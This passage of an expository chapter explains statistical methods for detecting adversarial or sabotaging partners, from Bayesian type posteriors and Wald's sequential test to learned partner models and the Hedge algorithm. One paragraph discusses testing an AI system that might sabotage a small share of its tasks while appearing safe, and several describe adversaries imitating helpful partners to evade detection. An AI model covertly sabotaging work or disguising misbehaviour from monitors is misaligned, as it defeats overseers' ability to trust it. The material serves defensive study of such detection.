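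We can use the KL divergence to estimate how many actions the predictor has to watch. To go from 10% to 95%, the odds must rise from 1/9 to 19, a factor of 171. The natural logarithm of 171 is 5.14, and dividing that by the KL divergence of 0.31 gives about 17 actions. The true average is slightly higher because the last refusal usually carries the odds past the target. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove an upper limit on the average that allows for this by adding the largest possible single step to the logarithm before dividing. For the workshop, the limit is 21 actions.

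The prior matters less than one might expect, unless it is zero, in which case no amount of evidence can change it. By the same estimate, a predictor that starts at 50% needs between nine and ten actions to reach 95%, and one that starts at 1% needs about 24.

The adversary's policy matters far more. The table below repeats the estimate for adversaries who behave increasingly like a helpful partner, assuming the predictor knows exactly how often each one assists. The last column shows how many more tools the adversary has withheld by then than a helpful partner would have.

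| Adversary assists in | KL divergence | Actions needed to reach 95% | Extra refusals by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of rounds | 0.311 | 17 | 5 |
| 75% of rounds | 0.092 | 56 | 8 |
| 85% of rounds | 0.012 | 420 | 21 |

The most careful adversary does the most total harm before the predictor catches it, even though it does the least harm per round. When deviations are small, halving them makes detection take about four times as long. Gauthier and colleagues confirmed this in a simulated game of soccer on a small grid, in which an attacker mixed its normal policy with a more timid one. Detection time scaled with the inverse square of the timid policy's share.

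An adversary that rarely misbehaves is also hard to rule out. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) considers an AI system that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that would sabotage 1% of its tasks at random if misaligned. Each test without sabotage multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.99, so it takes about a thousand such tests to bring the odds below 1 in 20,000. The paper presents this as a naive argument for safety because the calculation assumes that the system's strategy is fixed.

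### When to stop watching

The predictor may eventually have to decide whether to keep the partner or replace it. It could wait until it is 95% sure either way. If the prior probability that the partner is adversarial is 10%, two assists lower it to 4.7%, which is enough to clear the partner. This rule would clear 36% of adversaries after two rounds, because that is how often an adversary assists twice in a row. Few of the cleared partners would be adversarial, but mainly because there were few adversaries to start with.

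The statistician Abraham Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a test that limits the error rate for each type separately. The predictor chooses two numbers. α is the acceptable probability of accusing a helpful partner, and β is the acceptable probability of clearing an adversarial one. It then multiplies the likelihood ratios together, starting from 1 and ignoring the prior, and compares the product with two thresholds after every action:

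- If the product reaches (1 − β) / α, the predictor concludes that the partner is adversarial.
- If the product falls to β / (1 − α), the predictor concludes that the partner is helpful.
- Otherwise it observes another action.

With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. Three refusals in a row would reach the upper threshold, and eight assists in a row would reach the lower. Wald's approximation gives an average test length of about 9 actions if the partner is adversarial and about 12 if it is helpful.

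The thresholds follow from the definition of the likelihood ratio. Any history that ends at the upper threshold is at least 19 times as probable for an adversarial agent as for a helpful one, so the total probability of ending there is also at least 19 times as high for an adversarial agent. An adversarial agent ends at the upper threshold about 95% of the time, so a helpful agent ends there at most about 5% of the time. The same reasoning, with the types reversed, gives the lower threshold.

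Among tests with error rates at least as low, Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average, whichever of the two types the agent is. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies it to AI agents, for which every trial costs money. In one example, the tester wants to know whether an agent still passes 90% of its trials or has dropped to 80%. A test of fixed length needs about 109 trials, while Wald's test needs about 52 on average if the agent is still at 90%.

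Wald's test is also useful for monitoring people in positions of trust. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleagues applied a version of it to doctors' records and showed that it could have helped identify Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered his patients, well before he was caught.

When most partners are helpful, a test with a 5% error rate can be wrong in far more than 5% of its accusations. If ten of 100 partners are adversarial, the test would on average accuse 9.5 of them and 4.5 of the 90 helpful partners, so nearly a third of its accusations would be false. To be 95% sure of an accusation with this prior, the predictor would have to raise the upper threshold from 19 to 171.

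Some predictors never need to clear anyone and only need an alarm that can run indefinitely. Gauthier and colleagues show that the upper threshold works by itself for this purpose. For a helpful partner, the average factor by which one action multiplies the product is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4, which is exactly 1. Because the product starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average, the probability that it ever reaches 171 is at most 1/171. The predictor can therefore check after every action and stop at any time. An ordinary statistical test doesn't allow this, because each additional check is another chance of a false alarm.

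### More than two types

The same method works for any number of types. The predictor multiplies each type's probability by the probability of the observed action under that type, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In his thesis, *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (2015), Albrecht calls this kind of reasoning "pigeon-holing".

*Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination* combines it with planning. The name refers to Harsanyi's types and to the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose equation describes how to choose well when actions have later consequences. As Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2014), in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types in Multiagent Systems*, set it out, the algorithm has three steps:

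1. It calculates the posterior probability of each candidate type from the history.
2. For each action it could take, it works out how every type would respond, what it would do next, and so on. It then averages the payoffs of these possible futures, weighted by the probabilities of the types.
3. It takes the action with the highest average payoff, choosing at random if there is a tie.

Because the algorithm looks ahead, it can account for the value of information, which the earlier choice between asking and fetching left out. Asking a suspicious partner for one more tool may be a poor choice for this round but still worthwhile because of what the answer would reveal. But looking further ahead takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

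The candidate types can come from an expert, past data, or a program that generates them. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write possible policies as short Python programs and weighs them by how well they predict the agent's actions. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), the candidates are skills a teammate might be using, and the agent infers the current one from the teammate's individual moves.

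The types can also form a continuous scale like Levine's. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) limits the weight an agent places on another agent's reward to between 0 and 1, and calls this weight the degree of cooperativeness. The predictor starts with a probability distribution over this range and updates it after each action. It can then match the observed agent's estimated cooperativeness, so that it neither exploits a partly cooperative agent nor lets a hostile one exploit it.

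Baumann thinks the hard part is estimating how probable each action is at a given degree of cooperativeness. If both agents are in the same position and can see everything relevant, the predictor can base the estimate on what it would do itself at that degree. But if the other agent understands the situation differently, the predictor may mistake cooperation for hostility. Baumann did not test the method experimentally.

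### Will the belief become correct?

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compare three ways of combining the evidence from different rounds. The *product posterior* multiplies the probabilities that a type gave to the observed actions, as in the examples so far. The *sum posterior* adds them. The *correlated posterior* also uses a sum, but it assigns belief to combinations of types for all the other agents. The results below all assume that the true types are on the predictor's list.

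The product posterior suits an agent whose type never changes. If every candidate type has a prior above zero, the predictor's forecasts eventually become as accurate as if it knew the true type, though it may not identify that type. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with two types that cooperate as long as the other player does. After an uncooperative move, one stops cooperating forever with a probability of 10%, and the other with a probability of 50%. If the other player always cooperates, the two types behave identically, so the predictor can't tell them apart.

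In the workshop, these could be two partners who help until the predictor is rude to them. Suppose the predictor considers them equally likely, is rude once, and never gets help again. The probability of the more easily offended type is now 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. It will stay there because both types behave identically from then on, so the predictor knows exactly what its partner will do but can't be sure which type it is.

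Multiplication fails if the type can change from round to round. Suppose a coin flip before each round determines whether the partner is the type that always assists or the type that always refuses. After one assist and one refusal, the products for both types are zero, and the predictor has no hypotheses left. The sum posterior instead gives each type a point whenever it predicts the action, so with equal priors both probabilities correctly approach 50%, which is how often each type occurs.

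But adding gives the wrong answer when types behave randomly or often choose the same actions. In an example from Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, an agent always takes action A, and the predictor considers this type and one that flips a coin to choose between A and B. Each round adds 1 to the true type's score and 0.5 to the false one's, the probabilities they gave to the observed action, so the probability of the true type settles at 2/3 instead of approaching 1.

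The problem is even worse in the workshop, where the helpful type assists 90% of the time and the adversarial type 60%. If the partner is adversarial throughout, the adversarial type's score averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 per round, and the helpful type's averages 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. With equal priors, the sum posterior settles at a 47% probability that the partner is adversarial. If the partner is helpful, it settles at 41%, so even unlimited evidence barely separates the two cases.

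The sum posterior is guaranteed to converge to the true proportions if the types eventually become fully predictable and stop choosing the same actions. Albrecht and colleagues argue that the first condition is often realistic because learning agents tend to experiment less as they gain experience. On the second, they argue that designers should avoid listing very similar types anyway. Neither argument helps much with an adversary, which has good reason to choose the same actions as a helpful agent.

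The correlated posterior is for agents whose types depend on one another. If exactly one of two partners is always the saboteur, but which one changes at random, the sum posterior eventually gives a probability of 25% to each of the four combinations, including both being saboteurs and neither being one. The correlated posterior can eventually give those last two combinations a probability of zero. It needs the same conditions as the sum posterior, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents, reaching 1,024 for ten agents with two possible types each.

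| Posterior | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Types that stay fixed | Can rule out every type if types change |
| Sum | Types that change independently | Wrong if types are random or overlap |
| Correlated | Types that change together | Same as sum, and costly for large groups |

### Why the prior can still matter

Albrecht and colleagues tested whether the choice of prior matters if the evidence eventually outweighs it. They used 78 simple games with two players and two possible actions each. Their algorithm had a list of ten candidate types, one of which was correct, and they compared ten ways of setting the prior. The algorithm often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases in under 20. This is faster than in the workshop, probably because many of the candidates were deterministic, so one unexpected action ruled them out.

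Still, the prior often had a lasting effect on payoffs. It influenced the algorithm's first few actions, and the other player's reactions to them changed the course of the game. For example, some candidate types punished the algorithm for the rest of the game if it departed once from an expected pattern. Learning the true type a few rounds later could not undo this. In the workshop, a predictor that starts out suspicious and locks up its tools may offend a helpful partner before it has seen enough to trust that partner.

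In these games, an optimistic prior, which favored types with whom the algorithm could get high payoffs, consistently produced higher payoffs for the algorithm than a uniform prior did. A prior that favored a random half of the types had no consistent effect. Optimism seems to have helped because the algorithm began with actions that would work well with a promising partner and quickly corrected itself if the partner turned out to be different. This advantage might well disappear when a single mistake is very harmful, as it could be with a saboteur.

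### Finding an impostor in a team

All of these methods need a probability for each action under the adversarial type. *It Is Among Us* (do Carmo Alves, Varma and colleagues, 2024) presents *Bayesian Adversary Estimation*, which gets these probabilities by planning what an adversary would do. The predictor belongs to a team of agents that collect boxes on a grid. It knows that exactly one teammate is an impostor trying to reduce the number of boxes collected, but not which one. Its belief is therefore a single probability distribution over its teammates.

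The method repeats four steps:

1. At the start, every teammate is equally likely to be the impostor. With three teammates, each has a probability of 1/3.
2. The predictor simulates many possible futures. In each one, it picks a suspect at random according to its current beliefs. It then looks for its own best actions while the suspect tries to minimize the team's reward. This *adversarial tree search* gives each of the suspect's possible actions a value Q, the reward that the team can expect afterwards.
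3. It converts these values into likelihoods. The less an action is worth to the team, the more probable it is for an impostor:

   P(action | impostor) = 1 − Q(action) / (sum of Q over all actions)

4. It observes what each teammate actually does, multiplies that teammate's probability by the likelihood of the action, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the paper's example, moving left has a value of 0.891 and moving right 0.321, so an impostor would go left with probability 0.265 and right with probability 0.735. Two teammates go left and the third goes right, so the third's probability of being the impostor rises from 33% to about 58%, and the other two teammates' probabilities each fall to about 21%.

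Do Carmo Alves and colleagues tested the method in four scenarios, with 50 runs of each. They compared it with AGA and ABU, which match each agent's behavior to ready-made types, including an impostor type. They also compared it with OEATA-A, an earlier method designed to detect adversaries. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the true impostor:

| Scenario | Guessing | Bayesian Adversary Estimation | AGA | ABU | OEATA-A |
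|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 suspects, small grid, 1 box | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 2 suspects, larger grid, 5 boxes | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 suspects, boxes that one agent can collect | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 4 suspects, boxes that mostly need cooperation | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Bayesian Adversary Estimation had the highest average in every scenario, although its lead in the second was not statistically significant. OEATA-A did no better than guessing because it updates its beliefs about an agent only when that agent completes a task, and the impostor avoided completing tasks. With four suspects, OEATA-A took about 75 seconds per decision, compared with 10 to 14 seconds for Bayesian Adversary Estimation.

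The new method's results are still modest. Raising the impostor's probability from 0.25 to 0.35 takes a total likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, while a single refusal in the workshop has a ratio of 4. The predictor in these tests also knew its teammates' abilities in advance. When it had to estimate them too, by combining the method with AGA or ABU, the averages were 0.56 to 0.58 with two suspects and 0.27 to 0.30 with four.

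The formula for the likelihoods may be part of the reason. With two actions, it separates a harmful action from a harmless one fairly well. With more actions, each one accounts for a smaller share of the total value, so the likelihoods move closer together. If four harmless actions are worth 0.9 each and a harmful one is worth 0.3, the likelihood is 0.77 for each harmless action and 0.92 for the harmful one, a ratio of only 1.2. A different difficulty, according to do Carmo Alves and colleagues, is that the method learns slowly when impostors and honest teammates have few opportunities to act differently.

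The update also leaves out how a helpful teammate would act. In the workshop, a refusal was strong evidence because helpful partners seldom refuse. Bayesian Adversary Estimation uses only how likely an impostor is to take each action, which amounts to assuming that honest teammates choose every action equally often. If honest teammates in the left-or-right example instead went left with a probability of 0.735, the same observations would raise the probability that the third teammate is the impostor to 79% rather than 58%.

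Assuming exactly one impostor causes further problems. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, good behavior by one teammate makes all the others look more suspicious. If there are two impostors, evidence against one lowers the probability of the other. If there are none, the method still divides 100% of the probability among honest teammates, and the clumsiest may well get the largest share. The obvious remedy is to add the hypothesis that nobody is an impostor, but updating it requires the probability of each action for a helpful teammate, which the method leaves out.

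## What can a predictor do without a model of how adversaries act?

The methods described so far work if the predictor's list of types includes the agent's real type or something close to it. An adversary may match nothing on the list, but the predictor still gets a posterior, which can look as certain as a correct one.

### Certainty about the wrong type

Suppose the predictor again considers two types of partner, a helpful one who assists in 90% of rounds and an adversarial one who assists in 60%, and starts with a 10% probability that its partner is adversarial. The real partner hands over every tool except the torque wrench, which the repair requires. A fifth of the requests are for the torque wrench, so the partner assists in 80% of rounds.

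Each refusal still multiplies the odds by 4 and each assist by 2/3. At this rate of refusal, the log odds fall by about 0.05 per round. The table shows where a typical record leaves the predictor after 200 rounds, with a slightly less helpful partner for comparison:

| Partner really assists in | P(adversarial) | Predicted chance of an assist |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of rounds | 0.001% | 90% |
| 75% of rounds | 99.8% | 60% |

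Neither partner matches a type on the list, yet the predictor is almost sure about both, and a difference of five percentage points moves it from one extreme to the other. The posterior settles on the type whose policy has the smallest KL divergence from the agent's real policy. For the partner who assists 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.044 for the helpful type and 0.092 for the adversarial type, so the posterior settles on the helpful type. More rounds only increase the predictor's confidence. It also gives the torque wrench a 90% chance of arriving, when the true chance is zero. Albrecht and Stone warn that a model's predictions can be very unreliable if it leaves out factors behind an agent's decisions, such as which tool the predictor asked for.

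Albrecht and colleagues therefore call posterior beliefs "no measure of truth". A probability near 100% means only that the other types on the list fit the observed actions less well.

A wrong list of types can also make the predictor repeat the wrong actions forever. Suppose every type on the list eventually brings the hammer unasked, but the real partner brings it only on request. The predictor will keep waiting because it always expects the hammer in the next round. Albrecht and colleagues call a set of types *critical* if it can lead to an endless cycle like this, in which the predictor believes its actions are right but the task requires different ones.

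Albrecht and colleagues also prove that planning with an incorrect list of types can still be optimal if the listed types are equivalent to the real ones in a precise sense that concerns how the task unfolds. But a predictor facing a stranger doesn't know the real types, so it can't check whether this condition holds.

### Testing whether a type fits

One remedy is to check each type against the record by itself, without comparing it with the others. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a statistical test for this purpose. It works as follows:

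1. For each round so far, the predictor draws an imaginary action from the probabilities that the type gives for that round. Together, these actions form an imaginary record of what an agent of this type might have done.
2. It creates many such records, for example 51, and sets one aside as a reference.
3. It scores each record, including the real one, for how well it fits the type. One of the scores divides the probability of each action by the probability of the type's most likely action in that round, and averages the results.
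4. It calculates how far each record's score differs from the reference record's, averaged over the interaction so far. It then fits a bell curve that can lean to one side to the differences for the 50 imaginary records.
5. It divides the height of this curve at the real record's difference by the height at the peak. If the result is below 0.01, it rejects the type.

In the workshop, this score depends only on the number of refusals. The partner who withholds the torque wrench refuses about 40 times in 200 rounds. Imaginary records from the helpful type nearly always contain between 7 and 33 refusals, and those from the adversarial type between 59 and 101. The predictor should therefore reject both types, even though its posterior probability for the helpful type is close to 1.

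Counting refusals would not be enough if the probabilities changed from round to round. A partner who helps every morning and refuses every afternoon has the same total as one who does the reverse. In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's experiments, the test was very poor at rejecting wrong hypotheses when it scored records only by the overall frequency of each action. Adding a score that compares actions with probabilities round by round solved the problem, though one such combination of scores needed much more evidence when agents had many actions to choose from.

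The simulations covered 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each, with agents whose action probabilities changed at random, regardless of what anyone else did. The hypothesis was correct in half of the interactions. With suitable scores, the test made the right decision in close to 100% of rounds, whether or not the hypothesis was correct, and it did equally well with 2 and with 20 possible actions. With 10 imaginary records instead of 50, its average accuracy was still 90%.

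In a single check, the threshold of 0.01 rejects a correct type for about one record in 400, rather than one in 100, because a normal curve falls to 1% of its peak height about three standard deviations from the center, and only that share of records lies so far out. A predictor that checks after every action takes this risk each time. The alarm described by Gauthier and colleagues limits the total risk, but it requires a specific adversarial policy for comparison. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test does not require such a policy, but it does not limit the total risk.

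The results were worse for agents that react to the other player. In simulations with the same 78 games that Albrecht and colleagues used to study priors, the test generally accepted correct hypotheses but had mixed success at rejecting wrong ones, because it only uses situations that have come up. If a partner differs from the hypothesis only in how it reacts to rudeness, a predictor that is never rude won't detect the difference. When the researchers made the observing agent act at random, which created more kinds of situation, accuracy improved considerably. It remained fairly low for agents controlled by neural networks, partly because two such networks can have nearly identical action probabilities.

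A predictor that rejects all its types still can't determine whether its partner is hostile, since a clumsy helper could fail the test too. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that it could then create new types or use a cautious default such as *maximin*, choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is best. In the workshop, a predictor using maximin would probably fetch its own tools.

### Learning the hidden variable

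If nobody can write down the right types, a neural network may be able to learn how agents differ by training on records of many of them. Usually, an *encoder* compresses an agent's history into a short list of numbers, the vector z, and a *decoder* uses z and the current situation to give a probability for each possible next action. The vector is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity assumed to explain the agent's actions. It replaces the type, but nobody decides in advance what its numbers mean.

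Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average of this loss:

loss = −ln P(actual next action | situation, z)

If the decoder assigns a 90% probability to an assist, the loss is 0.11 when the partner assists and 2.30 when it refuses, so confident mistakes are heavily penalized.

This loss can make the encoder separate helpful partners from adversarial ones without any labels. Suppose half of the partners in the training data assist 90% of the time and the other half 60%. A decoder with no information about the partner does best by always predicting 75%, which gives an average loss of 0.562. If z shows which half the partner belongs to, the decoder can predict the rate for that half, and the average loss falls to 0.499. Training therefore favors an encoder that stores this difference in z.

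A few actions can't settle what an agent is like, so *variational* models replace the single vector with a probability distribution over vectors. Their loss has a second term:

loss = −E[ln P(actual next action | situation, z)] + c × KL(q(z | history) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution after it has read the history, p is a fixed prior distribution, and E is the average over vectors drawn from q. The KL divergence penalizes the encoder for moving away from the prior, so the encoder stores only information that improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The number c sets the size of the penalty. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) uses a variant in which the penalty depends on the distance from the previous estimate of z, which keeps the model's estimate of the other player from changing too abruptly.

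### The training population acts as the prior

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential early model of this kind, *ToMnet*, short for "theory of mind network". Its character net turns each of an agent's past episodes into a vector and adds the vectors up. Its mental state net summarizes what the agent has done in the current episode. Its prediction net combines the two to predict the agent's next action and other behavior, such as which objects it will pick up.

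In the simplest experiment, each agent had fixed probabilities for moving in four directions or staying put. The researchers trained one ToMnet on 1,000 agents that nearly always did the same thing, and another on 1,000 agents that behaved more randomly. After an agent moves left once, Bayes' rule gives it a 96% chance of moving left again if it comes from the first population, but only 25% if it comes from the second. The networks learned to predict roughly what Bayes' rule would, although nobody had programmed the rule into them.

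The networks also learned a prior over agents from the population they were trained on. When Rabinowitz and colleagues tested a network on agents from a different population, it made the kind of errors an ideal Bayesian observer would make with the wrong prior. A network trained on a mixture of populations learned to infer which population an agent came from.

With a learned model, the designer no longer has to write a list of opponent types, but the training data limits the model much as a list would. A saboteur unlike any agent in the data can mislead it, much as the torque-wrench thief misled the two-type predictor. This qualifies a common argument for learned models. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), which trains a program to defend computer networks, notes that classical methods typically need a known set of opponent types or access to records of what opponents did, and that learned vectors avoid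 both requirements.

Later research has mostly changed the encoder's inputs and training. According to *TransAM* (2025), a 2018 model by Grover and colleagues added a loss that helps the encoder tell agents apart. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses a similar *contrastive* method, meant to produce vectors that reflect differences in strategy but not random variation in an agent's play. Many early models, when deployed, needed the other agent's own observations and actions, which a defender seldom has. FOE-Dreamer's encoder uses only the defender's own recent observations and actions. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a version without an encoder, in which all opponents share one network and each has its own vector.

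### Predicting unfamiliar AI agents

In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used bargaining and negotiation games to test how well a learned model predicts the decisions of agents that differ from those in its training data. The 13 training agents had the same instructions but ran on different language models. The 91 test agents, which student teams had entered in a competition, all ran on closely related models but differed in their instructions, control logic and fixed rules.

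For each test agent, the predictor received up to 16 earlier games and predicted whether the agent would accept the current offer. Its input included the state of the game, the conversation and the internal activity of a small language model that had processed both. The predictor did not use the small model's own answer.

The measure of success was the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to an offer the agent accepted than to one it rejected. Guessing gives 0.5. In bargaining, the best version scored 0.67 with no earlier games and 0.83 with 16. A much larger language model, asked directly for a prediction, scored about 0.06 lower with the same 16 games. Removing the marker that showed which decisions came from the same agent lowered one version's score from 0.83 to 0.78, so the predictor was learning about individuals as well as about agents in general.

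These results are encouraging for prediction, even across rather different groups of agents. But an agent may reject an offer because it is greedy, cautious or badly programmed, and the predictor was not built to distinguish these causes.

### Why the vector may not contain a readable flag

Training rewards the encoder for predicting actions, and the most useful information for that may have little to do with helpfulness. If partners differ mainly in how fast they walk, z will mainly reflect speed. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that no fixed notion of intent is the most informative in every environment, and instead adapts the representation to the task.

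Even when z contains the information, it may be hard to find. Suppose a partner can be fully described by two numbers, its friendliness and its skill. An encoder could store these numbers directly, or it could store their sum and difference. The decoder can recover friendliness and skill from either pair, so both give equally good predictions, and training on prediction loss doesn't favor the more readable one. To read helpfulness from z, the predictor needs some agents whose intentions are already known.

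A designer can get a readable variable by supplying labels from the start. In *Behaviour-conditioned policies for cooperative reinforcement learning tasks*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) trained artificial partners to three levels of skill and recorded each partner's level. One network learned to infer the level from a partner's behavior, with a loss of −ln P(correct level), and a second network chose actions suited to that level. Together they did better than a single network that had to learn both tasks at once. The same design could output whether a partner is helpful, but someone would first have to create adversarial partners to train it on, and these would amount to a model of how adversaries act.

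Using a language model is a different shortcut that involves a similar assumption. *AutoToM* prompts a language model to judge whether a statement is likely, given the speaker's beliefs and goal, and uses the answer as the likelihood. Its instructions describe a speaker who wants to help as likely to say what it believes, and one who wants to hinder as likely to say something else. The goal can then still be inferred from what the speaker says, but a saboteur who tells the truth and breaks tools would not fit the description.

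### Separating altruism from self-interest

A middle course is to specify what the hidden variable means but leave its value, and everything else about the agent's goals, to be learned. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, do this with a scale like Levine's. They assume that an agent i in a group of n agents acts on this reward:

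total reward = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average of the other agents' own rewards)

The agent's own reward, rᵢ, is what it would want if it cared about nobody else. The altruism level λᵢ (lambda) corresponds to Levine's weight, so it is negative for a hostile agent. The predictor has to infer both from behavior.

Different combinations of λ and the partner's own reward can produce the same behavior. Suppose the partner brings a hammer to Ann, who values having it at 1, and its behavior implies that doing so is worth 0.5 to it in total. The partner could be altruistic, with λ = 0.5 and an own reward of 0. It could be selfish, with λ = 0 and an own reward of 0.5, perhaps because it enjoys the walk. It could even be hostile, with λ = −1, and make the trip despite helping Ann because it values the walk at 1.5.

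Now the partner works with Bo, who has no use for a hammer. The trip is worth 0 to the altruist, who has no reason to bring it. It is still worth 0.5 to the selfish partner, and it is worth 1.5 to the hostile one, who can now enjoy the walk without helping anyone. Observing the partner with Bo therefore distinguishes the three explanations, which no number of rounds with Ann could do.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this result, in which the predictor isn't given Ann's and Bo's rewards either. If it observes each agent in two groups whose other members behave differently enough, it can identify each agent's altruism level exactly and each agent's own rewards up to a constant. One extra agent is enough to form these groups. For example, three agents who work in pairs can form three pairs, with each agent in two of them. The proof assumes that the agents choose approximately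 rationally and respond to one another's actual policies, and that the predictor observes enough behavior to determine those policies.

For real records, they developed a method that first infers which policies could have produced the observed actions and then looks for rewards under which those policies are close to a good response to the other agents. They tested it in randomly generated games and in a simulated kitchen based on Overcooked, where two of three chefs work each shift. Each method had the same total amount of data to learn from. An error of 1 is what random guessing would give:

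| Method | Altruism error, random games | Altruism error, kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| New method, several groups | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| New method, one group | 0.352 | 0.076 |
| MAMQL (an earlier method), one group | 0.855 | 0.080 |

Using several groups clearly helped, although one group sometimes gave usable results. A second new method, which assumes that the agents' policies are in exact equilibrium, reached an error of 0.059 from a single group in the random games with three players, but it was much less reliable with four players.

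The kitchen experiment also showed that an AI partner designed to be kind can do harm if its model mixes up the two parts of the reward and so misjudges what others want. All the chefs in the data were slightly hostile to one another. The researchers used the inferred rewards to create an AI partner for a chef, and set the partner's altruism level themselves. A higher setting reliably made the chef better off with the new method but not with MAMQL, which in some cases left the chef worse off.

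These agents were all simulated and fitted the assumptions. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know one another's own rewards and that each agent is equally altruistic toward everyone. The second assumption is doubtful for people. If the partner brings tools to Ann because it likes Ann in particular, comparing its behavior toward Ann and Bo can give the wrong answer. The infants who expected a character to help only the same recipient again may have been making a more cautious inference.

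### Trusting sources by their record

The predictor can also make predictions without explaining anyone's behavior. Suppose it has to decide in each round whether a part is sound, and ten coworkers give their opinions before a test reveals the answer. Some of them may want the repair to fail. The *Hedge* algorithm weights each coworker's opinion based only on their past errors, regardless of why they made them.

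Simpler rules have serious weaknesses. Trusting all ten coworkers equally ignores their track records. Always following the coworker with the fewest errors so far can be exploited, because the coworkers can arrange for the current leader to be wrong in every round while the other nine are right. After 1,000 rounds, the predictor will have been wrong every time, while each coworker will have been wrong only about 100 times.

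Hedge is a compromise between the two. Let Lₖ be the total loss of source k so far, with each round's loss between 0 and 1. Here a wrong opinion counts as 1 and a correct one as 0. The predictor chooses the shares of trust pₖ that minimize:

(sum of pₖ × Lₖ) + (1/η) × KL(p ‖ equal trust)

The first term favors sources with good records, and the second penalizes departures from equal trust. The learning rate η (eta) sets the balance between them. The solution is:

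pₖ ∝ exp(−η × Lₖ)

The predictor gives every source a weight of 1 at the start, multiplies a source's weight by exp(−η) whenever that source is wrong, and follows a source picked at random in proportion to the weights. This rule has the same form as Ortega and Legg's response formula, with equal initial trust in place of habit and a source's good record in place of the observer's payoff.

People seem to behave much like Hedge when they learn the right answer after each judgment. In *The Delusional Hedge Algorithm as a Model of Human Learning* (Chuang, Zhu and Rogers, 2024), participants judged hidden fruits with advice from three sources. When the two less accurate sources outvoted the most accurate one, participants sided with the majority at first but gradually moved toward the accurate source, as Hedge predicts.

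### How much can bad sources cost?

*Regret* is the predictor's total loss minus that of the best source, which the predictor can identify only in hindsight. An upper limit on the expected regret follows from tracking the sum of all the weights:

1. With N sources, the sum starts at N. If the best source ends with a total loss of L*, its weight is exp(−ηL*), and the sum can't be smaller than that.
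2. In each round, bad advice reduces the sum. By a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma, the sum shrinks at least to exp(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value, where ℓ is the predictor's expected loss in that round.
3. After T rounds with a total expected loss of L, the sum is therefore at most N × exp(−ηL + η²T/8).
4. The lower limit from step 1 can't exceed this upper limit. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

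L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is the cost of starting without knowing whom to trust, and a higher learning rate reduces it. The second is the cost of overreacting to single rounds, and a higher learning rate increases it. The total is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the limit:

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

For ten coworkers and 1,000 rounds, η is 0.136 and each term is about 17, so the limit is 34. If the best coworker is wrong 100 times, the predictor should be wrong at most 134 times on average, even if the other nine are all saboteurs. With 1,000 coworkers instead of ten, the limit would rise only to 59. The limit grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so with ten coworkers it is 1,073 after a million rounds, or about one extra error per 1,000 rounds.

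### When Hedge is the same as Bayesian updating

Hedge and Bayes' rule both multiply weights by a factor in every round. They are the same update if each source gives a probability for every possible outcome, its loss is −ln P(actual outcome), and η = 1. The factor exp(−loss) is then the probability that the source gave to the actual outcome, so the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the product posterior with equal priors. If the sources are the candidate types on the predictor's list, Hedge gives the same beliefs about the partner as Bayes' rule.

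Without a model of how adversaries act, a predictor can average the probabilities given by N candidate types of agent. Its total loss then exceeds the best type's by at most ln N, or 2.3 for ten types. This bound holds even if none of the types is correct, but it only guarantees that the predictor does nearly as well as the best one. In the torque-wrench thief example, the best one is the helpful type, whose predictions are still off by ten percentage points.

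Hedge's update also has a Bayesian interpretation when opinions are simply right or wrong. Suppose the predictor believes that exactly one source is informative and that this source is wrong with a fixed probability ε. Each error then multiplies a source's odds, relative to a source that was right, by ε/(1 − ε), which equals Hedge's factor when η = ln((1 − ε)/ε). For η = 0.136, ε is about 47%, so Hedge updates as slowly as a Bayesian who thinks even the best source is barely better than a coin flip. It has to update this slowly for its guarantee to hold regardless of how errors arise.

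### What the guarantee covers

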